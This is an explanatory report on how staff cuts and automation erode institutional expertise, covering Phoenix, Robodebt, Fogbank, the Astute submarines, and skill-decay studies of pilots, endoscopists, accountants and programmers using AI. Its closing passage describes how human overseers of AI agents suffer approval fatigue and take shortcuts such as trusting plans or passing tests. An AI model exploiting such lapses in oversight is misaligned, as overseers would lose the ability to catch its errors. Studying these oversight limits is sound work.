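A commercial system called Dayforce will replace Phoenix, starting with three organisations in 2027–28. The preliminary cost estimate is more than C$4.2 billion, which doesn't include all the costs of moving departments to the new system. In January 2026 the government shortened the schedule by about three years, partly to avoid paying for two pay systems for so long. The auditors warned that the government would need to manage the risks of moving faster, and that uncorrected errors could carry over into Dayforce.

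### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt used much the same arithmetic as MiDAS, but government lawyers had objected to it before it started. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme set out the history in detail in its July 2023 report.

Compliance officers at Australia's Department of Human Services compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their tax records. If the two disagreed, an officer could ask the recipient or the employer for payslips before working out whether there was a debt. The department did about 20,000 of these reviews a year. Robodebt's projected savings depended on taking officers out of most of that work. Officers did not leave en masse before the change, and many experienced ones kept their jobs while the new method replaced their own.

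The department began a pilot in 2015 and expanded the scheme in 2016. The system took a person's income for the year, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight. Recipients who disagreed had to produce evidence, sometimes from jobs they had left years earlier. At its height the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week.

The average was likely to be wrong for anyone with uneven earnings. It also wasn't a legal basis for a debt, because the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised in late 2014 that the proposal did not fit the legislation. The version ministers approved in 2015 contained no explanation that it relied on averaging.

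Many recipients began complaining publicly in late 2016. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had long experience with the manual method, told managers and then the head of the department that the scheme was raising debts people did not owe. Officials replied to her but did not change the method. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal those rulings or apply them to other cases.

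In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averages alone and conceded a test case in the Federal Court. That was about three years after public complaints began and almost five years after the first legal warning.

Through its automated Robodebt scheme, the Australian government claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund the money, to pay A$112 million in a 2020 settlement and, in September 2025, to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The royal commission into the scheme heard about people who took their own lives after receiving debt notices.

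Robodebt's central fault was unlawful policy, and several people with the right knowledge pointed it out, so lost tacit knowledge did not cause the failure. Taylor's experience shows that an institution can keep its experts and still not benefit from them. Losing them would still have been worse. Taylor could see what was wrong because compliance officers used to check the payslips, and a recruit who had only worked with averages would have had less reason to object.

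### Automation that went better

These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often automation combined with staff cuts leads to disaster. Electronic tax filing in the United States is a counterexample. Fewer than a third of individual taxpayers filed electronically in 2001, and about nine in ten did by 2019. As paper returns declined, the Internal Revenue Service cut the number of centres processing them from ten to three and employed far fewer people to type in the figures. Electronic filing caused no failure like those in Indiana, Michigan, Canada or Australia, and electronic returns contained far fewer errors than paper ones.

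This change differed from the others in ways that probably mattered. It took about two decades, and taxpayers who preferred paper could keep using it. The typists' work required skill but relatively little judgement about whether someone had told the truth. Taxpayers, who were the people most likely to recognise a mistake, could also check the figures before submitting them.

Even this success left the agency with fewer trained people and buildings to deal with the millions of paper returns that piled up when the pandemic closed its offices in 2020. One good example doesn't establish a success rate, but it shows that cutting staff while automating doesn't have to end badly.

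### What the four failures share

| Case | Change to experienced staff | From launch to admission | People affected | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | About 1,500 moved to a contractor in 2007 | 17 months | Over 1 million denials, including correct ones | $437 million over 36 months | Acting |
| Michigan | About 400 jobs cut around 2013 | 38 months | About 40,000 falsely accused | $47 million to build, about $41 million in refunds and settlement | Noticing |
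| Canada | 1,200 posts replaced by 460 between 2012 and 2016 | 4 months | Over 150,000 with requests outstanding in June 2017 | Over C$5 billion | Acting |
| Australia | Officers taken out of most reviews from 2015 | Over 4 years from the pilot | About 433,000 | A$1.76 billion in unlawful claims, plus A$587 million in compensation | Acting |

The admission dates are matters of judgement. Indiana's is the date it formally complained to its contractor, and Michigan had promised more human checking a year before it disclosed its error rate. But Canada was clearly the quickest to admit a problem. The people Phoenix underpaid were government employees with unions, and they could compare each pay cheque with the one before. A welfare recipient with an unexpected debt might not know whether the government was right, and had much less influence if it was wrong.

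The people affected saw the errors early in every case. Officials had figures that looked better, such as satisfaction scores in Indiana, penalties in Michigan and reports in Canada that rated departments as ready. The auditors found that Canadian officials could not explain how they had calculated some of those ratings. The departments' own checklists, which were used in the ratings, showed that hundreds of employees might receive the wrong pay or none.

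All four governments also counted on efficiencies or savings before showing that their systems could do the work. This gave managers a reason to discount bad news, because taking it seriously meant giving up the savings or asking for more money. Experienced staff would not have removed that incentive, and in Canada and Australia they were among the people whose warnings had no effect.

Bad rules, unfinished software and unlawful policy produced most of the errors, and in three of the four cases people inside the institution had noticed them early. Losing staff and their knowledge did more to make the errors hard to diagnose and correct than to cause them. Michigan had to reopen more than 60,000 fraud findings after cutting a third of its staff. Canada had to hire and train advisers while its backlog grew, after paying experienced staff to stop doing the same work.

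## How long does recovery take?

Ten years after Canada launched its Phoenix pay system, the pay centre still had a backlog. NIFA lost more than half its staff but was paying its grants on time again within two years. Part of the difference is that the two figures measure different things. An agency's output recovers once it has hired new staff and they have learned the routine, but they need years to gain the experience that was lost. The agency may not know whether it can handle a rare failure as well as before until one happens.

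These measures differ most when almost no one who knew the work is left, as happened with an American warhead material and a British submarine.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material in the W76 nuclear warhead. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until 1989 and later dismantled the production line. In 2000 NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

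NNSA anticipated the problem and had a sensible plan. It would build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in a small surviving pilot plant, and develop a substitute material. But it soon dropped the substitute, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. NNSA had itself warned, in a review of an earlier warhead programme, that assumptions like "we did it before so we can do it again" are often wrong.

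The pilot plant ran until 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other weapons, and resumed some work in 2004. The new plant opened about a year after its target date of March 2005. In March 2007 staff found problems with the final batches. NNSA made Fogbank a priority across its laboratories and factories, in an effort called Code Blue, but completed the first refurbished warhead a year after its September 2007 target.

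The new Fogbank was too pure. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts the explanation that Los Alamos National Laboratory published in 2009. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and their version removed more of a certain impurity than the original had. That impurity subtly changed the material's structure, and a later production step depended on the change. Nobody had documented, tested or controlled the impurity in the 1980s. Once the new team understood this, it worked out how much of the impurity the material needed and added that amount.

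NNSA ended up understanding the material better than the workers who first made it. They probably did not know that their process depended on an impurity, and they had seen similar production failures without tracing them to it. The old process worked because its purification step happened to be imperfect, so even complete records of what the workers knew might not have been enough. A veteran might have noticed sooner that the new batches were different, but NNSA would probably still have had to find the cause by experiment.

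GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. About $22 million went to fixing production and $23 million to reviving the substitute. The other $24 million kept the Pantex assembly plant on standby, including maintaining technicians' skills while they had no warheads to assemble.

It is less clear how much of the delay was due to lost knowledge. In 2009 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the evidence didn't support a newspaper article's treatment of the delay as a sign of eroding expertise. GAO mostly blamed management, and noted that the plant's late opening matched the warhead's delay almost exactly.

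The dates partly support the critics. NNSA had allowed two years to perfect the process after the plant opened. The plant opened in about early 2006, and the agency said in 2009 that it had been producing Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. Its estimate of the relearning time was therefore about right, and the late opening used up half of the two years it had allowed. But NNSA needed those two years of relearning because it had lost the knowledge. Recovery took eight years from the start of the refurbishment programme, or two from the opening of the plant.

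### Why documents did not suffice

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They argued that if everyone stopped designing them for long enough, the world could partly "uninvent" them, and anyone who wanted them again would have to redo much of the original work. MacKenzie reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

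Part of the evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that its physicists expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. The physicists understood the theory as well as anyone, but they could not tell from it how much practical work remained.

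Espionage provides a rough test of what documents can do. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a description of the bomb that included a detailed diagram. The first Soviet test came four years later. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium, which took much of that time, so the delay doesn't show that the diagram was of little use.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapons designers, who said they relied on judgement because their computer models did not capture everything that mattered. New designers acquired that judgement by working with experienced ones and seeing how their designs performed in tests. It is hard to recover from files, which can record a successful design but usually omit which of the many small choices behind it were important.

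Fogbank counts against the strongest reading of "uninvention", because NNSA did get the material back, with the great advantage of knowing that it could be made. But NNSA recovered it largely by repeating the research, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would have expected. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one way to make disarmament hard to reverse, which would work only if rebuilding the knowledge is slow.

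NNSA could also tell when it had succeeded, because it could test each batch against the warhead's requirements. An office that has lost its experienced reviewers may have no such test. Its new reviewers can follow the old guidance and make decisions that look right to them, with no one left who would notice what was missing.

### The Astute submarines

Britain's Astute programme lost both people who could build submarines and people who could oversee the builders. RAND's *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study for the Ministry of Defence, describes how the ministry used to design nuclear submarines largely itself. It had hundreds of engineers and designers, and kept about 50 people at the Barrow shipyard to check the work. The yard had built all but three of the country's 26 nuclear submarines.

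After the Cold War the government wanted smaller budgets and a smaller role for itself. Employment at the yard fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The ministry cut its team there to four people and adopted a policy of "eyes on, hands off", under which the main contractor would manage most of the risks. In March 1997 it gave the contract to GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine. Officials assumed that skilled people leaving the government would go to work for the contractor, but many had already retired or changed careers. Almost 20 years had passed since the design of the previous class, the Vanguard.

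The yard had stayed open by building surface ships, which kept some people employed but gave them little practice at the harder job of building submarines. Its old submarine drawings had contained little detail because craftsmen used their experience to decide how to build what the drawings showed. New design software produced drawings that specified each step, which confused workers used to the old way. The software needed extensive changes before it could handle something as densely packed as a submarine, and few designers in Britain knew how to use it.

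The contract also tied payments to measures such as the volume of pipe installed, so the yard installed pipes, cables and vents before the design was complete and later had to rip some of them out. An official following those measures would have seen good progress. The extent of the trouble emerged only in 2002, more than five years after the contract began, when the programme was over three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget.

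In 2003 the ministry renegotiated the contract and asked for help from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder that still had experienced designers. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on Astute, roughly a dozen of them in Barrow and the rest over a secure data link. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard newer building methods. One of them eventually became the project's director.

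The first submarine entered service in August 2010. A 2009 audit had put its delivery 57 months late and the cost of the contract £1.35 billion (53%) above the original price. By 2011 the ministry had more than 30 people at Barrow, still fewer than it had kept there for the Vanguard class, though it may not have needed as many.

RAND considers the gap in design work a big contributor to these problems but does not estimate its share. The yard also changed owners three times in less than five years, the contract contained about 13,000 technical requirements that sometimes conflicted, and inflation was higher than the contract had assumed. RAND does not conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap. Keeping designers busy for years without a submarine to build would have been expensive too, and the mistake was to plan as if the gap would cost nothing.

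The yard had not tested the first submarine of a new class for almost 17 years, and mishaps followed the launch in 2007, including an oil pump failure that damaged two turbine generators. Staff at the Plymouth dockyard, who refuelled and repaired the navy's nuclear submarines, had some of the missing experience and could have helped with the testing, but they worked for a different company and nobody brought them in.

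### When the staff can still come back

Recovery can be very quick if an agency reverses its decision before people have moved on. On 13 February 2025, the US Energy Department dismissed probationary employees at NNSA. Officials told the Associated Press that up to 350 were dismissed, while the department said fewer than 50. By late the next day, the agency's acting head had withdrawn all but 28 of the dismissals. NNSA had trouble reaching some of the people it wanted back because it had already cut off their work email.

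Those employees had not forgotten their work overnight, so the recall restored staff rather than knowledge. The same offer two years later would have achieved less, because some people would have taken other jobs and those who returned would have been out of practice. At the rate David and Brachet estimated for paramedics who stayed in their jobs, only about 12% of a person's past experience remains useful after two years. Nuclear skills may well fade more slowly, but recalling staff becomes less useful over time in any job that needs practice.

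Mergers of government departments are a milder case, because most staff stay but work with different people and systems. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, built on research by Anne White and Patrick Dunleavy (2010) to estimate that a new department costs about £15 million to set up and up to £34 million more in lost productivity. Staff mainly lose track of who knows what, and that can apparently cost more than setting up the department.

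The cost of a loss does not show how long it lasts. In a hypothetical department with 2,000 staff who cost £60,000 a year each, £34 million would pay for 28% of a year's work. A loss of that size could mean that output was 28% lower for one year or 14% lower for two. The estimate is rough because nobody has a good measure of a policy official's output.

### Recovery times compared

The table combines these cases with cases from other parts of government. Some recovery times are measured from the loss and others from the attempt to rebuild, so they give only a rough idea of the range.

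| Case | Measure | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA dismissals, 2025 | Dismissals withdrawn | About a day, for all but 28 people |
| ERS | Research reports published | About two years |
| ERS and NIFA | Permanent staff | Less than three years |
| ERS and NIFA | Staff with more than two years' service | Still down 64% and 78% after two years |
| Bureau of Land Management headquarters | Vacant posts | Close to the earlier level after 22 months |
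| Fogbank | Usable material | Two years from the plant's opening, eight from the programme's start |
| Astute | First submarine in service | 13 years from the contract, with nearly five years of delay |
| Astute | Ministry staff at the shipyard | From 50 to 4, then over 30 by 2011 |
| US defence purchasing | Staff numbers | Ten years before a plan to replace about a sixth of those cut |
| Phoenix | Pay transactions waiting | Backlog remains after ten years |

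Staffing and routine output recover fastest in these cases. None of the cases has figures for the share of errors people caught before and after the loss, so they don't show how long oversight itself takes to recover.

### Ten years' experience takes ten years

Hiring more people doesn't shorten the time it takes a new hire to gain ten years' experience at an agency. For example, the ERS and NIFA figures from two years after the move count staff with more than two years' service, so they couldn't include anyone hired after the move.

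How long an office takes to replace its veterans depends on whether its less experienced staff stay. Suppose an office has 100 staff, of whom 40 are veterans with at least ten years' experience, 30 have between five and ten years, and 30 have less than five. If 30 veterans retire and the office replaces them with beginners, its headcount recovers immediately. It can have 40 veterans again within five years if the whole middle group stays. If the middle group leaves too, recovery could take up to ten years. Early retirement schemes are therefore more damaging when an agency also dismisses its newer staff or freezes hiring.

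Ordinary departures lengthen recovery. If 8% of recruits leave each year, only 13 of the 30 beginners will still be there after ten years. To have 30 veterans by then, the office would have to hire about 69 people at the start, and its ten remaining veterans would have to train them all.

Extra recruits help even less with rare events. Suppose a particular fault occurs at random, about once every five years. Someone who has worked in the office for ten years has an 86% chance of having been there when it happened at least once, compared with 33% for someone who has worked there for two. Hiring ten people at the same time does not raise that 33%, because they all work through the same two years and are present for the same faults.

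Many jobs don't take years to learn. The workers on López and Suñé's codfish line had learned nearly everything after 100 shifts, and many office jobs probably take months. The limit matters most for work like that at Hanford, where some project directors need up to ten years to qualify fully. Even there, an agency can partly get around it.

Rehiring former staff is the fastest way to recover lost knowledge, because they already have the experience. It works only if they are alive, willing and not too far out of practice. Fogbank had been out of production for 11 years when NNSA began planning to make it again.

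Transferring experienced people from elsewhere also works, as Electric Boat showed at Barrow, but the first submarine still took another seven years to enter service. This approach depends on another organisation having kept the skill. A transfer within one government mostly moves the shortage from one office to another, as the Bureau of Land Management's state offices found when they lent staff to headquarters.

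Better training is more promising, because trainees don't have to wait for known faults to occur on the job. They can work through ten years' worth of them in a few weeks of simulations or old case files. But a course can only cover faults that someone already understands well enough to teach. No course on Fogbank could have covered the missing impurity, because nobody knew it mattered. Practice on the real process is a better way to discover such things. NNSA's staff learned in the pilot plant that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the material, but GAO found that the agency did less of this work than planned and missed chances to learn more before the new plant opened.

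## How fast do people lose skills that a machine exercises for them?

People who stay in their jobs can still lose a skill if a machine takes over the work that exercised it, and newcomers may never learn it.

### What happens when practice stops

Psychologists have studied skill decay, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, for more than a century. In a typical experiment, people learn a task, take a test, go without practice for a while and take the test again. Researchers divide the change in the average score by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. A result of −1 means that the average person now performs like someone who was at the 16th percentile just after training.

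In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 178 such results and found an average loss of 0.95 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) repeated their analysis with studies from the same period, but included only skills that involve physical movement, such as inserting a breathing tube. The table gives the losses from both analyses, with the number of results behind each figure in brackets. Tatel's figures are for accuracy.

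| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues | Tatel, physical skills only |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

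(Arthur and colleagues' first row starts at one day. They found no loss over shorter periods.)

Neither column shows a smooth decline. In Arthur and colleagues' figures, people seem to have lost more after two weeks than after two months, probably because researchers tested different tasks at different intervals. Of the intervals where the columns disagree, the first week has the most results. Arthur and colleagues included tasks that also required factual knowledge, and Tatel concludes that they would have found much smaller early losses for physical skills alone.

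A larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combined 1,344 results from 457 reports and estimated that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13. If that difference is real, someone who has stopped practising may still work at a reasonable pace while making more mistakes. But in Tatel's dissertation, which covers nearly the same studies, the monthly rates for accuracy and speed were too close to tell apart statistically.

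Tatel estimates that accuracy falls by about 0.5 standard deviations after a three-month break, 0.7 after six months and 1.2 after a year. These are averages over very different tasks. The length of the break explained only about 14% of the variation in the accuracy results, and only 29 of the 493 breaks lasted longer than six months. People lost accuracy more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones. They also tended to retain complex tasks somewhat better than simple ones, though this wasn't clear for every measure.

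Even the steady monthly decline is uncertain outside physical skills. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combined 111 results on training relevant to organisations and found a smaller average loss of 0.38. Losses were larger after breaks of more than a day but did not grow steadily with time.

A person who supervises a machine also differs from someone who has stopped work completely, because they still see the task done every day, which might preserve their skills. But they mostly need judgement rather than movement, and the best estimates of decay exclude purely mental tasks by design. Flying requires both judgement and movement, and airline pilots have worked alongside automation for decades.

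### Pilots who watch the computer fly

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for the same pattern in pilots who had never stopped flying. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, including 623 in the previous year, mostly with computers handling much of the work. Only two said they ever practised with the autopilot and its guidance display both turned off.

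The pilots' hand-flying skills were a little rusty but largely intact. When they flew without either aid on the way to the airport, they went off course on one of 48 assignments and strayed from their assigned speed on seven, compared with four speed deviations under full automation. The differences were not statistically significant.

Navigation was worse. All 16 pilots had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Fifteen could still tune the equipment and 15 could fly to the beacon, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this was "flat-out intellectual work." Seven missed the point where they were supposed to abandon the landing if they couldn't see the runway, and six then flew the wrong heading. Four did not begin descending to an altitude they had just read aloud from the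 chart. Only one pilot completed the flight without any of these errors.

The researchers also secretly disabled the computer's warnings, then gave the pilots three faulty instruments. This tested separately how well the pilots noticed a fault, diagnosed it and intervened.

| Fault | Commented on the problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
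| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but they found the cause less reliably and often failed to prevent the consequences. In the airspeed test, 15 of the 16 pilots identified the problem, but eight set off the stall warning at least four times. An organisation that tested only whether its staff noticed faults would have missed these failures.

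Casner and colleagues didn't test the pilots before they began using automation or compare them with pilots who flew without it, so the results don't give a rate of loss. They show which skills were weak, and the pilots' own accounts of their training suggest that some of those skills had once been stronger. Some of the faults were also very hard to handle. In the airspeed test, no cockpit instrument gave a correct speed.

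The study offers a clue about whether people keep their skills by watching the machine. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the navigation computer on, compared with 5% when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow the flight closely keep their skills, while those who stop following it when the computer is navigating lose them. But with only 16 pilots, the explanation could easily be that some people are less attentive in general.

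### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from four medical centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marked possible growths on the screen, then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The drop was six percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and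 sex.

This is closer to a measure of oversight than anything in the shipyard or ambulance studies, because the doctors' job was to notice something easy to miss. But nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so we can't tell what share the doctors caught, and some of the fall could come from healthier patients in the second period.

Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the doctors' workload also rose, from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, and that tiredness might explain the drop. The study had no comparison group of centres that had never introduced AI, which would have helped to separate tiredness from loss of skill.

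Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, which was also lower than the rate before the AI arrived. Trials have generally found that such systems help doctors detect more adenomas, so either the doctors had become worse even with help, or something else had changed, such as the workload or the patients.

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for such a quick drop. The doctors were experienced and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so they had not stopped practising. If the AI was responsible, it more plausibly changed how they paid attention. A doctor who is used to a box appearing around each growth may search the screen less actively when there is no box. That habit could form within weeks and might also disappear quickly, but three months of data can't show whether detection later recovered or continued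 to fall.

### An accounting firm that removed its software

Skill loss is usually hard to see while the machine is still doing the work. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm that discovered it by removing the software. The firm, which the paper calls AccComp to hide its identity, is an international accounting firm based in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. The researchers went there in 2016 to ask about automation in general and learned by chance that some of its accountants were struggling to do a job the software used to do.

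The job was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. Firms spread the cost of an asset over several years, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. In AccComp's country, the charge in a company's accounts can differ from the one in its tax return. Suppose a company charges €2,000 a year for a machine in its accounts and €2,500 on its tax return. The difference is €500 after one year and €1,000 after two. Someone has to track it as it grows, or it becomes hard to trace. The written rules give little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly from experience.

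AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a specialised program. Accountants entered the price of each asset and a depreciation method, and the program calculated everything else. It also kept up with changes in the law, suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask, and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form.

AccComp took some sensible precautions. The program could display explanations of its calculations, and its maker offered training. The firm also appointed one accountant as the "key user", who attended outside courses and passed the lessons on to the rest of the team.

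But the program worked so well that the precautions seemed pointless. The accountants rarely opened the explanations. One, Amy, often stopped listening during internal training because the program took care of the details. Another, Mary, copied the program's suggested answers into replies to the tax office. The accountants submitted the program's reports without checking them, although they were still legally responsible for the contents. Because managers saw faster work and fewer errors, they encouraged outside training but didn't require it, and they never tested what the accountants knew.

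This went on for about seven years. In 2015 senior managers decided to replace the program and AccComp's main accounting system with a single new system, so that all staff would use the same software. They didn't realise how much the accountants relied on the old program. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The key user was unhappy with the decision and left soon afterwards, taking much of the firm's remaining expertise.

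Some months later, the tax office and AccComp's clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounting and tax figures. The accountants had forgotten, or never known, that recording them was part of the job, because the program had always done it. AccComp had to call in consultants from the program's maker to find the error and correct the reports, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures now.

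The department head, who knew the work well, asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the program's report.

Recovery was slow and fairly improvised. The accountants looked up old client records in an offline copy of the program and tried to work out how it had calculated its figures. They studied the program's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. AccComp held workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to remove the program, their skills were clearly improving. The firm then began to automate some of the repetitive work again.

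The study relies on 25 interviews with 16 people, some of whom were recalling events from years earlier, and nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after. Poor planning also contributed to the failure. If the managers had listed everything the old program did, someone might have noticed that the new one left out a step. But the accountants were the obvious people to write that list, and they no longer knew what should be on it.

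Cases like this are rarely documented, because firms have little reason to admit that their staff have forgotten how to do their jobs, and researchers seldom study what happens after an organisation abandons a system. Frimpong (2026) notes in *AI Debris* that Amazon's biased hiring tool became famous, but there is no independent account of how it affected recruiters' judgement after the company dropped it.

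### Skills that never form

AccComp's accountants made the same mistake for different reasons. Sue had extensive experience with fixed assets, but became unsure how to do the work after years of leaving it to the program. Amy and Mary had joined the department around the time the program arrived, and could handle standard cases but had never learned the finer points.

Losing a skill and never learning it differ in how quickly the problem develops and how hard it is to fix. An expert's skill fades over months or years, while a beginner who relies on a machine from the first day can't do the job unaided, however long they stay. An expert who has lost a skill also has something to build on. People start to relearn a task as soon as they try it again, which is why researchers who measure skill decay prefer to use the first test after a break. A beginner has to learn from scratch and needs somebody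 to learn from.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two short tasks using a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant, and the others had to write the code themselves. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. They finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap was on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. The programmers without AI had already practised this, because they ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. Debugging is also the skill programmers need most when checking AI-written code.

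Shen and Tamkin assigned people to the groups at random, so their experiment is stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study. It is also much narrower. The experiment took about an hour and the quiz came immediately afterwards, so the gap might later close as people kept using the library at work, or widen if they kept asking the AI to do everything. Participants used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect from agents, which leave the programmer less to do.

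Some people used AI and still learned. Programmers who asked it for explanations, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65% or more, while those who handed over most of the work averaged below 40%. The programmers chose their own approaches, so the better learners may simply have been more interested or more able.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* by assigning Turkish high school students to practise maths with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers, or no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, then 17% worse on an exam where nobody could use it. Students with the hint-giving chatbot did 127% better in practice and about as well as the students without AI on the exam. So AI doesn't have to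 stop people learning, but even the hint-giving chatbot produced no measurable gain once students had to work without it. For both chatbots, practice scores were a very poor guide to what students could do alone.

### Doing a task and judging it

Most of these studies tested whether people could do a task without the machine. An overseer has to judge whether the machine has done it properly, which may be easier. Many people can tell that a translation reads badly without being able to write a better one. If people can still judge the work after losing the ability to do it, deskilling matters less for oversight than it first appears.

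A person who can no longer do a job may still be useful for raising the alarm, provided the error is visible in the result. AccComp provides some support for this. Clients and tax officials, who had not done the firm's calculations, noticed the mismatched balance sheets, but it took consultants who understood the calculations to find the missing step. Similarly, nearly all the pilots noticed the faulty instruments, but far fewer responded well.

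*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) is a small German study of how confident people are when they check AI's work. It surveyed students and staff at a technical university three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 people in successive rounds. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Each round included four maths problems, and people who used ChatGPT rated whether the answer was right and whether they could prove it.

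Accuracy fell from 95% on the simplest problem to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, people's confidence that their answers were correct exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Their confidence that they could prove those answers was about 14 points lower. Hümmer and colleagues conclude that AI has moved the difficulty from finding solutions to checking them.

The figures don't show that anyone's ability to check answers had declined. People do worse on harder problems with or without AI, and the study had no group that worked without it. The participants also changed between rounds. Most importantly, the researchers asked participants whether they could verify an answer but never tested whether they could. The results are better evidence of overconfidence than of lost skill. The researchers suggest that future studies test skill more directly by giving people AI solutions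 with deliberate errors and seeing who finds them.

### People who got better

Professional Go players have improved since computers overtook them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their play changed little for decades, then rose after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also began to try more moves that nobody had used before.

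Go players may have copied some opening moves from computers, but Shin and colleagues found that their decisions also improved when they departed from known sequences. Go players study with AI but have to play every move of a match themselves, and they find out within hours whether they won. AccComp's accountants had a program that was just as good at its job, but for seven years they never had to work out an answer before seeing the program's.

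## Can thinned-out staff catch the errors of today's AI agents?

AccComp's accountants stopped checking a program that did one kind of calculation. An AI agent may search the web, edit files, run code and then write a report on what it did, and staff have to judge all of it.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how hard it is to oversee an agent. Users must do this while finishing their own work, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. It also asks for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they are approving, which researchers call approval fatigue. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. People keep using these shortcuts because they usually work.

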